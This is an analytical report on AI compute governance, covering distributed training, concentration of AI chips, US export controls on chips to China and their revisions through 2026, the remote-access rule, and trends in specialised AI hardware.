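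Copies that train alone for longer diverge more, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. In the basic version, each site also has to hold the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores gradients and running averages alongside the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1.1 terabytes at every site, or the memory of 14 H100s. Barnett therefore mentions limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response.

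It helps to keep two kinds of distributed training apart. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, but a single company ran them and they were hard to miss. The harder case for governance is a run that joins many small clusters over ordinary internet connections. Such runs have so far been much smaller than frontier ones, and what matters is whether they are catching up. If they are smaller by a factor G and grow by a factor r each year while the frontier grows 5x, the gap closes after log G / log(r/5) years. For illustration:

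| Present gap | Distributed runs grow 10x a year | Distributed runs grow 20x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000x | 10.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 10,000x | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |

If frontier growth slowed to 2.5x a year, matching growth in the supply of chips, a thousandfold gap would close in 3.3 years at the faster rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that such growth would last. A small run can grow quickly while it uses a tiny part of the hardware that its organisers could recruit, just as ordinary training runs did before about 2018. To keep growing, it eventually has to recruit many more machines. Matching Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 580,000 gaming cards at 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, even with no losses from poor connections, broken machines or owners who leave. A run at the EU threshold would take about 12,000, which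 is much more plausible. A distributed run could also reach a particular ability without catching up with the frontier, because the computation needed for that ability falls every year as efficiency improves.

Scattered training is also harder to recognise. Ansari reports that software can tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy using measurements such as power draw and network traffic, but the accuracy drops when a customer divides the work among several providers. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to disguise their work. Barnett suggests that internet companies or intelligence agencies could look for signs of distributed training runs, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade the internet companies.

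### Which changes would be hard to undo

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that they had to. *The Closing Window* imagines an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold, gathers all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, tracks new chips and restricts research that would undermine these rules. It then lists 15 developments that could put such an agreement out of reach and grades each by how easily governments could reverse it:

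| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips | Continued algorithmic progress |
| Political influence of AI companies | Losing track of new chip production | New kinds of AI, and more use of inference |
| States refusing inspection | Distributed training | Building a catastrophically dangerous model |
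| Weak deterrence and enforcement | Failure of limits on research | Releasing such a model |
| | Dependence on AI and public support for it | Releasing a model that can survive on its own |
| | Geopolitical change | |

Most of the last column concerns information. Nobody can withdraw a published method, and a developer can't prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy of a model, because training itself creates many copies on many chips. Like Sastry and colleagues, Barnett therefore wants oversight to begin before a dangerous model exists. The developments also make one another worse. As methods improve, the threshold has to come down, which brings the rules to smaller clusters, the ones governments are most likely to have lost track of.

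The grades are one researcher's judgement, and the entry for algorithmic progress needs a qualification. Governments can't reverse progress already made, but they might slow future progress. If the most valuable methods appear only at large scale, a limit on large training runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective. Patel and Han's results suggest otherwise, since researchers could use very little compute to find better ways to filter data. Restrictions on research would then have to cover ordinary work on small machines, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

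Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would justify acting early at almost any date, so its strength depends on how burdensome the measures are. Recording where large stocks of chips are and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips would impose little burden, and would be useful even to a government that never wanted to halt AI development. An international ban on large training runs would be more burdensome, and the evidence on efficiency is too uncertain to say how long it would remain effective.

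### Most chips are still in large data centres

The main reply to this pessimism is that computing power remains concentrated. Barnett agrees that the great majority of it, weighted by performance, is in relatively few large data centres. The leading developers' share is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the total and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the total tripled each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

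Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the total. Cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller developers and companies running open-weight models used much of the rest. An authority that watched only the five largest developers would miss most of the world's AI chips, though it could reach many of them through the cloud companies that own them.

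A small share of the world's AI compute can also be a large absolute amount. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. One percent of that is 200,000, and at 40 percent utilisation they could do 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than Grok 4's training took. An authority could locate 99 percent of the world's AI compute and still be missing enough for a training run larger than any known in mid-2025, if whoever held the missing chips could bring them together or train across several sites. In practice, the missing chips would probably be divided among many owners with no common purpose. But the stock tripled in 2025, so one percent of it would soon be enough for a much larger run, and better methods would reduce the compute needed for any given ability.

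## US export controls and the changing definition of a restricted chip

The most ambitious attempt to withhold computing power is the set of US controls on selling AI chips to China, written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Manufacturers release new chips every year, so BIS defines a restricted chip by limits on its measurable properties. Chip designers then know exactly what they may still sell. In setting limits, BIS is therefore also predicting which properties will matter for AI, and it has revised its predictions almost every year since 2022.

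### The limits of 2022 and 2023

Under the first rules, announced on 7 October 2022, a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because the chips in a large training run constantly share results.

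Nvidia's A100 met both conditions for restriction. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992 (312 times 16), and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800, so the H800 was legal to sell in China even though its score was more than three times the threshold. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which suggests that good engineers could cope with the slower links.

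Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), a law-firm briefing, called further significant changes "virtually guaranteed". Those changes came in October 2023, when new rules dropped link speed as a criterion and, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, adopted performance density instead.

The arithmetic score also got a name, total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes it as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times their bit length. The rate is doubled because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced silicon. Without a limit on performance density, a seller could offer many small chips, each under the TPP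 limit, for the buyer to join together.

For data-centre chips, the 2023 limits were:

| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Seller must notify BIS first | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Seller must notify BIS first | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside every row. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. Dividing that by its silicon area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The H100 has about the same silicon area, but its TPP is 6.7 times as high.

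### Why a chip with little arithmetic can still write quickly

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. A task is arithmetic-limited when its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates, and memory-limited when it depends mainly on how fast data arrives from memory. The performance limits in the 2023 rules covered only arithmetic. The H20 could do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but its memory was faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

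When a chip generates text for one user, memory bandwidth limits its speed because it has to read all of the model's weights to produce each token. Its top speed in tokens per second is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights in bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H100 can read 48 times a second and the H20 57 times. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens, so at 57 tokens a second its calculating units are idle about 97 percent of the time.

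A company that serves many users can read the weights once and use them to write one token for each user. The reading then costs no more than before, while the arithmetic grows with every user:

| Users served at once | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,531 | 1,829 |
| 64 | 3,063 | 2,114 |
| 256 | 12,251 | 2,114 |

The H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 users, and the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 44. These figures are theoretical maximums and leave out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip must read separately for every user. Long conversations therefore make speed depend more on reading memory, which favors the H20. The H20 also has more memory to hold them (96 gigabytes, against the H100's 80).

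Initial training differs from text generation because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. A 10²⁵ FLOP run that would occupy 2,900 H100s for 100 days would need about 19,500 H20s to finish in the same time. The limit on arithmetic thus made training much more expensive but did little to slow text generation.

Memory bandwidth, the H20's strongest feature, became more important each year. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, generate far more text than earlier models, both in use and during reinforcement learning. BIS had left bandwidth unrestricted less than a year before the industry started to depend on it.

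### A measure that multiplies by bit length

Developers have been moving to numbers with fewer bits, which take less memory and less time to multiply, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Multiplying either speed by its bit length gives about 15,830, so a seller cannot change a chip's score by quoting its speed in another format.

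However, the amount of useful work a chip can do at a fixed score does change. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits and 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. If developers learn to train as well with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, a chip just below the limit can do twice as much useful work for them without any change in its hardware or legal status. DeepSeek, for example, did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits.

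New designs can also raise a chip's TPP without helping every buyer. When a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. National Law Review puts Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 and its successor, the B300, at 54,000. The B300 is no faster at 16 bits. The whole 50 percent increase comes from 4-bit operations, so a company that trains with 8-bit numbers would gain nothing from it. The B300 performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, because a 4-bit multiplier needs so little circuitry that designers can fit far more of them on the chip.

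The training thresholds in EU and state law count operations regardless of bit length. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in half the time, although its total processing performance (TPP) is the same.

### Memory controls and the decisions on the H20 and H200

BIS first restricted memory in December 2024, targeting Chinese chip designers that needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to place beside their own processors. The rule covered HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package, which included every type then in production. It did not cover HBM that Nvidia had already packaged with an H20, so H20 sales continued. The same measures put 140 Chinese companies on an export blacklist, according to ETN's *USA asetti lisää kiinalaisyrityksiä mustalle listalle*, a Finnish trade report.

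Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was restricted if its designer was not approved. One way a foundry could overcome this presumption was by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These scheduled increases are a rare case of BIS basing a limit on a projection of ordinary hardware.

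In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

A larger reversal came on 8 December 2025, when, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, with memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits and the government had blocked in April. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the usual refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP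 below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Compute Law Blog (2026) reports these limits but incorrectly says that the H100 exceeds them; it is well below both. This time, BIS drew the limits to fit the two existing chips named in the rule, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919.

The rule has many conditions. An outside laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive there. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exports' combined TPP may not exceed half that of the seller's shipments to US customers. This limit rises with the seller's US shipments, much like a compute threshold tied to the largest model.

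Other conditions concern what happens after the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries, and the buyer must screen its customers. The exporter must also certify that nobody will use the chips for military or intelligence purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy*. Laboratory tests can confirm a chip's speed but not how a buyer will use it. Ansari finds that export controls depend on verifying end use, detecting diversion through other countries and stopping buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing any of these.

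### The rule on rented compute

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which bought Nvidia hardware legally and sold access over the internet. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). That did not settle how the requirement applies when a Malaysian company owns the chips and a Chinese company only uses them.

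On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on this practice. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies with Chinese parents access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. National Law Review calculated the equivalent as 334 B200s or 223 B300s. TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the same omission that made the H20 possible, so the H100 and the H200 count equally toward the threshold even though the H200 reads its memory 43 percent faster.

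A threshold of 758 H100s is low for training. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips running for 100 days perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 8-bit numbers, they could reach the EU's threshold in a little over six months. A customer who wants to use the chips together can't avoid the limit by splitting them between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers".

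The rule makes sellers do much of the work of identifying users. A chip seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the chips' owner needs permission if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

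The rule has two important gaps. It covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts compute that customers use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

BIS's legal authority is less certain than the rule's wording suggests. The agency had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had supported a bill that would let it regulate that service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says its 2023 rules already applied wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. A company that relied on the old advice might challenge the new reading in court.

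The rule took effect on 19 November. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that guidance from 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. BIS will decide these requests case by case, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

### How many months the rule might buy

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. Only clusters of more than 2,000 chips are much use for training the most advanced models, and rented chips supply a third of China's compute in those clusters, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. China's total in such clusters would then be equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site alone to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. ChinaTalk describes its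 numbers as illustrative.

The model measures delay, meaning how much later China's large clusters reach a given total than they would have without the rule. If compute grows by a factor g each year and a rule removes a fraction f of it, the delay in months is

12 × ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g

If the rule stops half of the rented compute, and rentals are a third of the total, then the fraction of compute lost, f, is one sixth. If China's compute grows 2.5x a year, the rate for the world's chip supply, this loss causes a delay of 2.4 months.

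ChinaTalk's own estimate is larger. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. Part of the reason may be that the rented share would have kept growing without the rule. The formula comes close to ChinaTalk's result if rentals would have reached half of the total and China's compute doubles each year:

| Rented compute stopped | A third rented, 2.5x growth | Half rented, 2x growth | ChinaTalk's estimate, end of 2028 |
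|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | A little over 2 |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 5.0 months | A little over 5 |
| 80% | 4.1 months | 8.8 months | A little over 8 |

The most important assumption is in the first column of the table. ChinaTalk calls it the rule's reach and finds that it explains about half of the spread in its results. Reach depends on how much rented compute the rule legally covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how much compute leaks through anyway. If the rule covered 95 percent of rented compute, BIS granted licences for a fifth of that, and 30 percent of the rest leaked, the reach would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 53 percent.

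None of those numbers is known yet. Coverage should be high unless BIS interprets the recommender exemption broadly. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs both recommender systems and AI models, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which of the two a chip is used for. Leakage could also be large. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

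About 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. This makes enforcement easier, because inspectors could cover most of that compute by watching three sites, at least until the tenants move. But officials decide whether to do so, and forecasting their decision has little in common with forecasting chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, told Hindustan Times in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the effect was "all going to come down to enforcement".

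A delay in compute also need not cause an equal delay in capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a joint US and UK government assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to stay narrower than the compute gap, because followers can learn from leaders' published work and model outputs.

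### Do controls slow rivals or speed up substitutes?

Most of the evidence that export controls slow Chinese developers is the effort those developers have made to avoid them. The leading laboratories kept using Nvidia chips for their flagship models despite government pressure to buy domestic ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 servers in Thailand. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, about as much compute as China's whole rented pool, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. These plans suggest that the companies had no equally good alternative at home.

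In *AI American Dream*, Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith supports the export controls and credits them with much of this gap, though part of it reflects how fast Nvidia has improved.

There are early reports of delays since the November rule. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally due that month, may slip into 2027, and a person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. These reports rely on unnamed sources. Zhipu's model was already behind schedule within a week of the rule taking effect, so something else probably delayed it first.

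The opposing argument is that controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, quotes Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, who says that these companies now have the whole Chinese market. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that China has had four years to develop alternatives to the tools it can't import, and that supply could improve from 2027.

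Triolo also reports, however, that Chinese chipmakers currently have more orders than they can fill and that developers still prefer Nvidia. If Chinese chipmakers can already sell every chip they make, blocking the sale of another Nvidia chip doesn't increase domestic production this year. It does strengthen the incentive to build factories and adapt software, which takes years to show results. Beijing's current five-year plan favours domestic technology anyway, so some of this investment would have happened without the controls.

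Both arguments can therefore be right about different periods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to restrictions later. Export controls would then delay China now at the expense of some future control over computing power. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much happens in AI during those months of delay. The best evidence of how fast China is developing substitutes for restricted chips will be whether a model trained entirely on Chinese chips can match the leading models.

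### What a rule-maker would have had to forecast

An official writing the October 2022 limits would have needed to know how well developers could train models on chips with slower links. That depended on software, and experiments that deliberately slowed the links on existing chips could have partly answered the question. Even a short test would have been worthwhile, because Nvidia needed only months to design around the limit.

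To anticipate the H20, BIS would have had to forecast demand for text generation. Calculations available in 2023 showed that text generation depends on memory. Its future share of the industry's work was less clear, but company estimates that Sastry and colleagues cited a few months later already gave inference the larger share. BIS may have left out memory bandwidth on purpose because its main concern was training. If so, it wrongly expected training and text generation to remain separate, when reinforcement learning was about to combine them.

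The direction of change in number formats was easier to foresee, because chips had been gaining faster low-precision arithmetic for years. BIS could have published a schedule for lowering the TPP limit as 8-bit training spread, just as it later published one for raising the transistor limit. This could have backfired, because a lower limit covers more ordinary products. The limit of 4,800 already covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia responded with a slower version for China.

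By contrast, the TPP of Nvidia's fastest chip rose from 4,992 for the A100 in 2020 to 54,000 for the B300 in 2025, or about 60 percent a year. A fixed limit therefore becomes stricter relative to the best chips, and evading it becomes more valuable. In 2022, a Chinese buyer gained little by smuggling an A100 instead of buying an A800, but by 2025 a smuggled B300 had 23 times the TPP of an H20.

The 2022 controls also omitted rental, which had nothing to do with chip design. Cloud companies had already been renting out computing power for well over a decade. A limit on each customer's total compute, like the one BIS adopted in 2026, requires less guessing about future chips but much more information about where chips are and who is using them.

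## Chips built for one kind of AI work

US export rules rate every AI chip by the same measure of arithmetic performance, but the chips are becoming less alike. Some companies now design processors that do little except run neural networks, and a few design processors for a single stage of that work. These differences affect what a chip costs, which factories can make it, and how easily an authority can recognise and count it.

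### From general processors to matrix multipliers

A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in most computers, has a small number of powerful cores that can each follow different instructions, which suits programs whose next step often depends on earlier results. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying long lists of numbers and adding up the results. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does this faster because it has thousands of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data.

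Nvidia specialised further in 2017 by adding tensor cores, which are circuits for matrix multiplication. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor cores could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in a cycle. The result has 16 entries, each the sum of four products, so a tensor core does 64 multiplications and additions per cycle. To make room for AI arithmetic, Nvidia has cut back the 64-bit circuits that many scientists need. AMD kept them, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AMD's best chip of 2025 does 64-bit arithmetic 63 times as fast as Nvidia's.

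Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is less flexible than a GPU. Its main part is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip fetches each number once and uses it many times. Amazon's Trainium has a similar grid. These chips save the energy and circuitry that a GPU uses to direct many independent cores, but they handle irregular calculations less well. They also need their own software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that a model trained on one chip may not run well on another without changes.

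At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a dollar bought 5.9 times as much computing power from Google's TPU v6e as from Nvidia's H100, and 4.4 times as much from Amazon's Trainium2. Nvidia's GB300, which contains its B300 chip, offered 2.3 times as much. An outside customer would save less on the Google and Amazon chips than these figures suggest. The two companies make them mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin.

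### Separate chips for reading and writing

A language model answers a question in two stages. The first, prefill, processes all the prompt's tokens together and depends mainly on fast arithmetic. The second, decoding, writes the answer one token at a time and depends mainly on fast memory, as the H20 showed.

One chip can do both, but the compromise gets worse with each generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years. The amount of arithmetic a chip can do per byte fetched from memory has therefore doubled about every two and a half years, and more of that capacity goes unused during decoding.

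Huawei sells its Ascend 950 in two versions. According to Epoch AI, both have the same computing silicon, but the memory of the 950PR, which is meant for prefill (reading the prompt), delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT's delivers 4. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Suppose a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters reads a 10,000-token prompt and writes a 500-token answer. Reading takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 1.4 seconds on either chip at full speed. Writing is limited by memory speed, so it takes at least 22 seconds on the 950PR but only 9 on the 950DT.

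The American companies Groq and Cerebras designed chips to make decoding as fast as possible. They keep the weights on the processor itself, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from outside. The weights sit in static memory (SRAM), which is very fast but bulky, usually taking six transistors to store one bit. Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, an unsigned benchmarking page, lists Groq's chip with about 230 megabytes of memory and 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 300 of these chips. Without delays between chips, they could in theory write more than 1,100 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 on an H100. Cerebras avoids many of those delays by making one processor from almost an entire silicon wafer. Its third-generation wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the same model fits on two wafers.

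| Design | Main gain | Main cost | HBM? | Advanced packaging? | Leading-edge factory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Runs almost any AI work, with mature software | Price and power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Cheap computing for their owners | Flexibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Reads prompts without scarce memory | Writes slowly | Probably not | Some, to join its dies | No |
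| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Writes faster than the 950PR | Needs scarce memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groq's first chip | Very fast writing | Hundreds of chips for one large model | No | No | No (14-nanometre process) |
| Cerebras's third wafer | Very fast writing, with few links between processors | Difficult to manufacture and cool | No | Its own wafer-sized kind | Yes, or close to it (5-nanometre process) |

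(A die is a single piece of silicon. A process measured in fewer nanometres generally fits more transistors into the same area.)

### How fast chips are improving

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential to each measure:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years |
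| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |

The figures for price are the weakest, because Nvidia rarely publishes one and about a third of the chips had none.

In two earlier studies, Epoch AI found growth of only 36 percent a year in 16-bit speed and 30 percent in 16-bit speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Epoch's sample of 170 devices included many that AI developers seldom use, and Epoch measured tensor cores separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to tensor cores in the year they appeared, so their trend includes the resulting jump in speed. Tensor cores and the 16-bit circuits introduced a year earlier together raised speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that jump adds roughly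 14 percent a year, and without it growth in 16-bit speed would have been nearer 43 percent. The higher figure fairly describes what buyers got, but a forecaster who extends it assumes that designers will find more improvements of that size.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, puts the rate much higher, with AI chips becoming 1,000 times faster between 2016 and 2024, or about 138 percent a year. But the comparison moves from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a method that skips some multiplications by zero and works only on suitable data. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130 times, or 84 percent a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little or no room to shrink number formats further.

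The same issue affects Epoch's more recent estimate that performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so it measures what the industry bought rather than what designers released. Growth was nearly flat until mid-2024, then rapid as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch measures performance by TPP, which counts the B300's extra 4-bit speed. Epoch's quarterly figures show performance per dollar rising about 2.5-fold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For a buyer who uses 8-bit numbers, the increase is closer to 2.1-fold, which lowers the annual growth rate between those dates from 40 percent to about 31 percent.

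Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than speed. Epoch AI reports that efficiency grows roughly 40 percent a year and doubles every 2.7 years, but these figures don't match, since 40 percent annual growth would double it in about two years. Doubling every 2.7 years means growing 29 percent a year, which fits better with Epoch's example of the B200 doing about three times as much work per watt as the A100 from four years earlier. At either rate, efficiency is improving too slowly to hide AI data centres, because the computing power of new chips grows 2.5x a year and the electrical power needed to run each year's new chips therefore grows 1.8x to 1.9x.

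### What China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

That percentage depends on how chips are converted to H100-equivalents. Epoch used TPP here, which makes a B300 equal to 3.4 H100s. Its sales database compares 8-bit speeds instead, which makes a B300 equal to only 2.3. If all of Nvidia's output were B300s, Huawei's share by 8-bit speed would be nearly 6 percent. Huawei is far behind by either measure, and Epoch thinks Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice.

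SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips will use. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect, which may explain why Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the 950.

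The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei. Epoch expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but with Nvidia getting nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would then still produce around 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made that year, it would reach about 11 percent.

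Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384 Ascend chips at high speed, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But its largest sites remain small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2.

Imports can therefore provide more computing power than several years of domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since three million H200s can do as much arithmetic as all the chips Huawei would make in 3.4 years at its 2026 rate.

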